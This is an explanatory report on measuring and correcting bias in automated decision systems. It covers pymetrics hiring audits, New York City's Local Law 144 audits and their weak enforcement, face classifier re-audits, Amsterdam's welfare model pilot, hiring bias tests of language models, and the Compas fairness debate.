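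The optimist's rule can reward an organisation for having little data, since a small enough group will almost never provide proof of a problem. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect in 18 standard datasets and did not find it. Scores under both rules tended to rise as they added data, because the models also became more accurate. But under the optimist's rule, an organisation that already suspects a problem still has a reason not to look for proof. The pessimist's rule gives it a reason to collect data, but rejects good models whenever a group is too small to provide proof that there is no problem, and could reject every model if the group is rare enough.

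Developers face similar choices when they use statistical evidence during training. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces a method that penalises a model mainly for gaps too large to be chance. This avoids losing accuracy to correct gaps that are only noise, but a real gap in a very small group may go almost uncorrected.

### Examining the decision process

However small a group is, an investigator can ask what the model learned to predict, who decided the recorded outcomes, which features could act as proxies and whether staff apply the cut-off consistently. The health care algorithm used costs to stand for health needs, which would be a reason for concern about any group with poor access to care, even one with only 20 patients. Paired-input tests, within their limits, also work for a group with few real applicants.

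This kind of investigation requires expert time and access that companies may refuse. It can identify a likely source of harm without showing how many people are affected, and its conclusions depend on investigators suspecting the right cause. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic meant to distinguish disparities caused by misleading features from those caused by wrong labels. It was correct in all 144 simulated cases in which they correctly specified the proxy features. When they specified the wrong features, it missed all 48 cases in which proxies were the cause, with no indication of an error.

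## Audits of hiring systems and the laws that require them

An employer with thousands of applicants may still have too few from a minority group to audit hiring for any one job. Combining the results for many jobs makes the sample large enough, but it can hide a disadvantage that exists in only some of them. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters using records from pymetrics, which sold hiring software to large employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

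### The pymetrics records

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8 per cent of applications did not receive a recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues treat these applications as rejected, because an average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read.

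Fifty employees is a small training set. If 9 per cent of them were Black, roughly the share among applicants who stated their race, the model would have four or five Black employees to learn from. The label is also questionable, because a model that looks for people who resemble current staff can reproduce any bias in how the employer hired them, as the St George's program did with bias in admissions.

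The company knew of such risks and aimed to debias every model. In a study it funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The company's own researchers later reported that, when they pooled results for all employers and positions, no group's selection rate was low enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules.

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled the data, they reached the same conclusion. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, for Black applicants, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. They then tested each position separately, because US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

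| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for many tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The last column uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, so roughly four of the 82 positions may be false alarms. The researchers rely mainly on these corrected figures, but note that the uncorrected figures may matter as much in law because a regulator can investigate a single employer.

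The 82 positions received 25.9 per cent of all applications from Black people, and the 47 positions received 14.7 per cent of all applications from Asian people. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

### How pooling hid the gaps

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, explains the discrepancy with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Averaging across jobs cancels out the two patterns.

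Dilution probably explains more of the actual result than cancellation, because very few positions had adverse impact on White applicants. The missing recommendations amount to 29 per 100 applications from Black people at the 82 positions, but only about 7 per 100 across all positions.

Averaging the positions' impact ratios instead of pooling the applications would not have revealed the problem either, because the average for Black applicants was 0.84, which also passes. Grouping similar jobs would not have helped much. In computing and mathematics, 8 of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact on Black applicants after the correction, but the ratio for the whole occupational group was 0.81, which passes.

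Testing by position is limited by a shortage of data. About 60 per cent of applicants had not stated their race, and the researchers had no names from which to infer it. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They could therefore test for adverse impact on Black applicants at only 772 of the 1,746 positions.

The researchers expect that they undercounted the positions and people affected, and the number of applications to the flagged positions supports this. On average, each of the 82 received 488 applications from Black people, compared with no more than about 166 at the other positions tested. A simpler explanation than larger gaps in the models for popular jobs is that the test had too little statistical power at positions with fewer applications. The missing data on race could also bias the results in either direction if people who state their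 race fare differently from those who do not.

Comparisons by race and sex together gave similar results. Positions with adverse impact on Black women received 43.8 per cent of Black women's applications. The method may account for part of that high figure, because a low impact ratio is more likely when more groups could have the highest selection rate.

The study does not establish why the gaps arose. The games did not explicitly record race, so some features of people's play must have differed between groups. The training data may have included too few minority employees to make the models reliable, or the current staff may have been poor examples of good employees. A model can also pass a fairness check on the vendor's sample but fail one on real applicants if they differ from that sample.

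Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of job performance, so they could not tell whether the rejected applicants would have done the work well. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule is only a benchmark.

Comparing groups can also miss harm to individuals. The company reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so different models often produced similar decisions about the same person. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. In a simulation of 939 applicants and 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant, so no one was rejected by every model. But applicants would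 have needed to apply to 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected by all of them to below 0.1 per cent, instead of the ten expected if decisions were independent.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, permits the kind of pooling that hid the gaps at pymetrics. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor check it every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), lets an employer rely on data from several employers if the employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The pooled data can cover different types of job.

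The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For tools that give scores, *The Rules of the City of New York* replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can miss gaps at the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, but the employer interviews only the top scorers, who make up 12 per cent of one group and 4 per cent of another. The official impact ratio is 1, while the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

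An auditor may omit the impact ratio for a category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The summary must still explain the omission and give the number of applicants in that category and their selection or scoring rate, so readers can often calculate the ratio themselves.

The 2 per cent rule is a poor guide to reliability, which depends mainly on the number of people in a group, not its share of the data. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 19,000. Yet one of the city's own examples, with 168 applicants, includes a ratio for four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, because they make up 2.4 per cent of applicants. Three of the four scored above the median, giving a ratio of 1. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67.

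DCWP has not set a standard for statistical significance. If an auditor decides there are too few real cases, the audit can use test data. The guidance requires an explanation of where the test data came from but sets no other standard for it. Auditors may not infer anyone's race or sex. This avoids the errors of guessing race from names and addresses, but it leaves applicants who don't report their race or sex out of the calculations.

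Employers need not act on a low impact ratio, but other laws against discrimination still apply. DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### What employers published

Few employers seem to have published audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for them from July 2023 to November 2024 and found 44 reports from 31 organisations, some of which were software vendors. Many reports covered several tools or jobs, so there were 116 audits in all. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500 had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent of them use software to track applicants.

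The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. When an audit is missing, an outsider therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) call this *Null Compliance* and conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced employment discrimination or increased it.

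Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the published audits, always in comparisons that involved race. The reliability of the figures varied widely. In 54 per cent of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor follows the rules and divides by the highest selection rate. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the result could not be used to assess how the tool treated people.

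Missing data about race and sex were a more common problem, affecting 83 per cent of the audits. Ogbanufe (2026), in *Towards Using AI Bias Audits As Inputs For Red Teaming and Performance*, found that the share of applicants with missing data ranged from under 3 per cent to over 50 per cent. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far such gaps could change the results by supposing that everyone with missing data belonged to the same group:

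lowest possible selection rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

In another of the city's examples, a tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27 to 66 per cent, and the impact ratio from 0.51 to 1.27, assuming the rate for White applicants stayed the same.

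That assumption is extreme. If Black people made up the same share of the unknown group as of the known applicants, that group would include about 38 Black people, and the ratio would be between 0.77 and 0.94. The audit still could not show whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

Among published audits that disclosed how many people had missing data, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28 per cent under the milder one. The law does not require auditors to report the selection rate for people who did not state their race, although doing so would narrow these ranges without auditors learning anyone's race.

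Tools are also hard to follow over time. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, and some employers or auditors replaced the old report at the same web address. Few reports included a version number, so a change in the ratios could reflect a new model, new applicants or a different choice of data.

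### Weak enforcement

The city relied largely on complaints to enforce the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account, describes a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller called this system "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set.

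The two reviewers looked at the same companies, so their different findings suggest that DCWP missed problems that were visible in public documents. The potential cases are unproven, however, and breaking the publication rules is different from discriminating against applicants. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. DCWP agreed to follow most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

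Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analysis division. The firm expects the department to make algorithmic decisions a priority and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, which is enough to change employers' behaviour if the city imposes them.

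### Rules in Europe and federal policy in the United States

The European Union's AI Act focuses more on how developers build a system. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also look for gaps and possible biases in the data and take steps to correct them. Under strict conditions, the Act lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose.

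Other articles apply once a system is in use. Developers must limit the risk that a system that keeps learning will train on its own biased outputs. They must also collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and employers must monitor how it operates.

Unlike an annual table of impact ratios, these duties address underrepresentation, wrong labels and feedback. But the Act sets no maximum gap between groups, and developers of hiring software can generally assess their own compliance. There is also no evidence yet of how well the duties work, because the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date for hiring systems as 2 December 2027.

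U.S. federal policy has moved away from disparate impact, the legal principle behind the four-fifths rule. Under this principle, a hiring test that disadvantages a group can be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, unless the test is job-related and necessary for the business. In April 2024, several federal agencies warned in a *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* that unrepresentative or imbalanced datasets could lead to unlawful discrimination.

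A year later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact. The Justice Department went further in June 2026 with an opinion against the EEOC's hiring guidelines. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, calls the administration's policy an attack on a foundational protection and argues that the disparate impact principle suits AI well because it concerns whether a screening tool measures what the job requires.

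The principle is part of the Civil Rights Act, which an executive order cannot repeal, so applicants can still sue. State and city laws also remain in force. But federal agencies are now less likely to investigate an employer for a low impact ratio, so enforcement depends more on individual applicants, who rarely have the data to show that a tool disadvantages their group.

### Whether the method or the law failed

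Most of the failures in New York came from the law's design and enforcement. The pymetrics study used the same impact ratio as the city's audits and found gaps in dozens of positions by analyzing positions separately instead of pooling them. Likewise, the Comptroller's staff found many more potential violations than DCWP without a new statistical method.

Several changes would make the audits more informative. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact separately for each position. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report disparities across the full range of scores and want the city to keep every audit in a public archive. They also argue that such laws need actionable requirements and strong enforcement.

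Even a well-designed law would leave many gaps undetected. The average position in the pymetrics data had about 88 applications from people who identified themselves as Black. By the formula for the minimum detectable gap, an audit of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about 16 percentage points or more. If all applicants had stated their race and the proportions had stayed the same, there would have been about 220 such applications, and the minimum would have fallen to 10 points. Correcting for testing hundreds of positions would raise the minimum again. Smaller employers and smaller groups would often have too few applicants for a useful comparison.

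Stricter rules could also reduce the data available. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage vendors from sharing records or asking applicants about their race. They suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a legal right of access, as the EU has done for the largest online platforms. For their study, pymetrics provided its records voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block publication.

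## What happened when audited systems were corrected

New York City requires employers to publish impact ratios but not to improve them, so its audits cannot show whether corrections work. Better evidence comes from systems measured before and after a change. Changing the health care algorithm's label reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients at the same risk score, by 84 per cent, but only in an experiment on the developer's data. Researchers have also compared successive versions of commercial facial analysis software and language models, and Amsterdam tested a corrected welfare model on live applications.

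### Gender classifiers before and after an audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. They first had to deal with the shortage of minority cases in existing test sets. One US government set of 500 public figures included about 22 women with darker skin (4.4 per cent).

"Gender Shades" introduced a test set of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type. The set included about 271 women with darker skin, so one mistake changed that group's error rate by less than 0.4 percentage points.

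The original tests took place in April and May 2017. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated them in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the percentage of faces each classifier got wrong.

| Company | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
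| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | – | – | – | – | 22.5 |
| Amazon | – | – | – | – | 31.4 |

In 2017 the three companies' overall error rates were between 6 and 12 per cent, which gave little indication of how badly the products worked for darker-skinned women. Poor photographs were not the main reason. South Africa's portraits were sharp and evenly lit, but Microsoft's classifier still misclassified 24 per cent of the darker-skinned women in them, while making no mistakes about men or lighter-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may not be fully responsible either, since it may be correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

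By 2018, Microsoft's product misclassified about four darker-skinned women, down from about 56. Error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed close to zero, and each company's overall error rate fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. The old and new versions were tested on the same photographs, so most of the original errors at Microsoft and Face++ cannot have been irreducible, because the photographs contained the information needed to avoid them.

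### How much credit the audit deserves

In 2018, Amazon and Kairos had error rates for darker-skinned women similar to those of the other three companies a year earlier. This suggests the audit made a difference, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. The researchers also did not choose companies at random. They added Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study.

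The timing is stronger evidence that the audit prompted the corrections. The researchers sent their results to the three original companies on 19 December 2017, before publication. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months. The largest gains were for the group the audit had singled out, and both IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced their updates. The audit very probably sped up improvements that the companies might have made eventually anyway. Naming several competitors at once may have helped, because none of them would have wanted to be the last to respond.

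Statements from IBM and Microsoft imply that they used more varied training images, which would make the improvement a successful correction of underrepresentation. But the companies did not disclose what was in the new training sets or whether they also changed the algorithms, so the re-audit cannot separate the effect of the new data from that of any algorithm changes.

A good result on this test does not guarantee a good result elsewhere. The companies did not have the test set, but the published paper contained enough detail for them to rebuild it, and they could have tuned their products to similar portraits. NIST's 2019 tests of face matching, a different task, still found large gaps between groups in false positives. A company's own figures can also understate its errors. The re-audit found that IBM's software had an error rate of 17 per cent for darker-skinned women, but IBM reported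 3.5 per cent because it counted only predictions with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent.

Correction also had drawbacks for people outside the audit. To make its data more diverse, IBM collected photographs of faces from Flickr, a picture-sharing site, whose users had not agreed to this use. The company left the face recognition market in 2020 without closing the remaining gap in its product.

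### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

Amsterdam faced a harder problem, because nobody can tell from a welfare application alone whether it deserves an investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a model the city built to choose which applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced, and in more than half of cases they find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and be right more often.

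The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including assets and previous benefits, but not sex, nationality or postcode. The city also dropped age after objections from a council of benefit recipients and advocates, which wanted the whole project stopped.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the model with the city's cooperation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The training data left out everyone caseworkers had never suspected, much as a lender has no repayment records for people it refused. The city also admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgement.

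The city tested the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. According to the Pulitzer Center, it also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

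These comparisons use the city's chosen measure, the false positive share, which is the proportion of all people in a group who are wrongly flagged. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much the results depend on the measure.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
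| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The non-Dutch rate is 1.3 times the Dutch rate on the city's measure, but 1.7 times the Dutch rate when only people who did not warrant investigation are counted. The two ratios differ because only about 40 per cent of the non-Dutch group were labelled as not warranting investigation, compared with 53 per cent of the Dutch group, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch group could become false positives. The last row shows a disparity in the opposite direction, an example of the general conflict between measures.

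The city then reweighted the training data. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The false positive shares for the two groups became almost equal. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

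Unusually, Amsterdam had also audited its caseworkers. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the first model's pattern. The reweighted model looked fairer than the caseworkers and was 20 per cent more accurate in internal tests.

### The reversal in live use

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. This time it wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The journalists reported that it also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project that November.

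Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse says the model completely replaced caseworkers' screening, which would leave no direct comparison, while the Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications in parallel.

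The reversal has several possible explanations. The mismatch between the training data and real applicants almost certainly contributed to the number of flags, because a model trained on a file in which half the cases are suspect will greatly overestimate how many applicants are suspect. Lighthouse concludes that the cut-off, a risk score of 0.56, was too low and that raising it would have solved the problem of excess flags. But a low cut-off produces too many flags for everyone, and does not by itself explain why the burden moved from one group to another.

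Reweighting may have overcorrected the model. It weakened the link between nationality and the label in data on people whom caseworkers already suspected. If that link was weaker among all applicants, or had changed by 2023, the same weights would have pushed the model too far in the other direction. This cannot fully explain the results, because the gap between men and women also reversed and the city had not reweighted by sex. However, the effect on parents shows that a correction for nationality can change the results for other groups.

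Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of men and 12.2 per cent of women, a relative difference of 22 per cent. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of 2.2 points would not be significant. If the rates were 20 and 24.4 per cent, the gap would be just large enough to be significant. To detect the 2.2-point gap reliably, the city would have needed about 6,300 applications. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, which might have provided roughly enough applications.

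The investigators' labels could also have produced the pattern. A flag counts as wrong only if investigators find no problem, so if they were quicker to find fault with men and non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags on those groups would have counted as wrong. This explanation would fit both the pilot and the audit of caseworkers. But city staff also judged the first model's flags, and the gaps in its errors between groups went the other way.

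The available data cannot separate these explanations. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their code to officials, who ran it and returned totals. The totals covered sex, age, citizenship and parenthood separately, so they could not show how the model treated combined groups such as migrant women. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its own report. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

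Stopping the pilot did not remove bias from Amsterdam's welfare system, because the city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the Pulitzer Center's article appeared.

### Language models and further training

Developers correct language models mostly before release. A model first learns from a vast collection of text, including any prejudice in it. During post-training, developers then steer the model towards the answers they prefer, including away from discriminatory ones. The main hiring studies test finished models, not the same model with and without post-training, so they are weaker evidence of what caused any change than a before-and-after test would be.

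Earlier models often showed familiar prejudices. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) asked models to write messages telling job applicants the outcome of their application, and varied only the applicant's first name. Overall, men with typically White names had the highest acceptance rate and men with typically Hispanic names the lowest, although the order changed with the wording of the request.

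Other work suggested that correction could remove open prejudice but leave a hidden form behind. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and others in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Instructing the models to be fair only masked the bias. *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues) similarly reports that models that pass direct tests of prejudice can still rely on stereotypes when they choose between two candidates.

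The paired-CV test by Gao and colleagues covers 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model decided whether to invite an applicant to a telephone interview. The table gives the gap in invitation rates, in percentage points, for seven of the models. A positive number means the model favoured White or male applicants.

| Model | Released | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
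| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White applicants or men, although Gao and colleagues had no completed results by sex for one of them. Most of the gaps are small. The largest is 5.8 points in favour of women, for Claude 3 Haiku. That model invited about a quarter of applicants, roughly 22 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women, so its impact ratio is just below the four-fifths threshold.

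Neither of GPT-5.4-mini's gaps is significant, but it gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,775 of the 24,024 Black and White pairs, or 7.4 per cent, a higher share than GPT-3.5-turbo's 5.8 per cent. The name could therefore still decide the outcome for an individual applicant. Unlike GPT-3.5-turbo's inconsistencies, those of GPT-5.4-mini were almost evenly split, with 871 favouring the White-named applicant and 904 the Black-named one. Some of them may be arbitrary, but the model may also systematically favour one group in certain jobs and the other group elsewhere, which an average over all the jobs would hide.

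The change from one generation to the next is also less certain than the table suggests, because only one of the models dates from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues tested that model, GPT-3.5, on applications for teaching jobs and found the opposite of Gao and colleagues' result. The model rated women above men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants above White ones. The pattern persisted when they reworded the instructions, told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines, left out the interview transcripts, or moved the school from a diverse district in Texas to a mostly White one in West Virginia. The teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and the difference in task could also explain why the bias ran the other way.

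### Overcorrection and hidden gaps

Overcorrection replaces one group's disadvantage with a disadvantage for another. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of the teaching experiments, suggests overcorrection as a possible reason why women and people of colour received higher ratings than White men. The experiments eventually covered 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and the differences were often only a few percentage points. The journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), says that the cause is unclear and offers post-training only as a hypothesis.

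The hypothesis is plausible because Gao and colleagues found that the models which most favoured Black applicants also tended to favour women, as one would expect if developers had trained against both kinds of prejudice at once. They suggest that early rounds of post-training overcorrected and later rounds moved models towards neutrality, citing OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5-turbo through GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4-mini. But GLM-5.1, the newest model they tested, still favoured Black applicants by 1.6 points. The reversal could also have another source, such as recruitment texts in the training data that encourage women and minorities to apply.

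Nobody designed the reversed gap as a remedy for discrimination by human recruiters, though some people might welcome it as compensation. Its size depends on which model an employer buys, and it applies whether or not that employer's recruiters discriminate. As evidence of such discrimination, Keita and colleagues cite a US field experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names reduced the rate of contact from employers by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues object to a gap in either direction because equal treatment is the basic requirement of a screening tool.

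Small gaps in simple tests may also understate the problem. Keita and colleagues cite 2025 research by Karvonen and Marks, who added realistic details to the hiring task. Simple instructions to avoid bias then stopped working, and the models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

A preference for women in one decision does not carry over to the next. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older models to estimate a suitable salary, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the male version a higher average estimate, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent. GPT-4o-mini, one of the five, was more likely to invite women to interview in Gao and colleagues' test, but as a recruiter in this one its average salary estimate was $899 higher for the male version.

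Part of that pay gap came from wording rather than directly from sex. The male CVs used words such as "decisive" and the female ones used words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often write about men and women. When both versions had the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of the four models when tested as recruiters, but in only one when tested as senior experts. An audit that only swapped names would therefore miss much of the gap, and an audit of interview decisions would miss all of it.

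In mortgage lending, models have shown the older pattern of bias against Black applicants. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment in which models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical ones, although the researchers found that these disparities could be eliminated. A developer cannot assume that a model that favours Black job applicants will treat Black loan applicants fairly.

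### Success on easier and harder tests

The corrections look less successful as the tests become more demanding. The face software companies had the easiest test, because the right answers were known immediately, the test set included plenty of people from the worst-served group, and the re-audit used the same photographs as the original audit. On that test, two of the three companies nearly closed the gap. The re-audit did not test the products in the apps and services that used them, where lighting and poses vary more.

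Researchers have tested language models in a wider range of tasks, though mostly with invented applicants. Developers seem to have reduced the models' preference for White and male names in interview decisions, but not reliably in pay estimates or loan decisions. Companies also replace these models every few months, so a good result is soon out of date.

Only Amsterdam tested its correction on new people whose cases had real consequences, and only its correction clearly failed to hold up. If the city had stopped after the reweighted model's encouraging results, Smart Check would have looked like a success too. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register was last updated in September 2025. It lists the model as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

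## Arguments over whether bias can be removed entirely

Amsterdam's first welfare model looked worse for non-Dutch applicants on three measures and worse for Dutch applicants on a fourth. Conflicts like this follow from arithmetic when groups have different base rates, and the best-known argument that nobody can remove bias entirely is based on them. Other arguments start from how models learn or from the choices people make when building them.

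### Why unequal base rates cause unequal errors

The public controversy over Compas, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, involved two different measures of fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as White people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups.

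Both claims were true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects them with an identity:

false positive rate = [b/(1 − b)] × [(1 − v)/v] × t

Here b is the base rate, v is the share of flags that are correct, and t is the share of true cases the model flags. Suppose v and t are both 80 per cent in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of one group will reoffend and a fifth of the other.

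| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged (t = 80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged (so that v = 80%) | 100 | 40 |
| **False positive rate** | 20% | 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But among people who will not reoffend, those in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the second.

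In the records Chouldechova analysed from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended. If the same share of flagged defendants had reoffended in both groups, and the risk score had flagged the same share of reoffenders in each, these different reoffending rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher, partly because the score flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders. Some critics said ProPublica had chosen too low a cut-off, but a large gap in false positive rates remained at the higher one they preferred.

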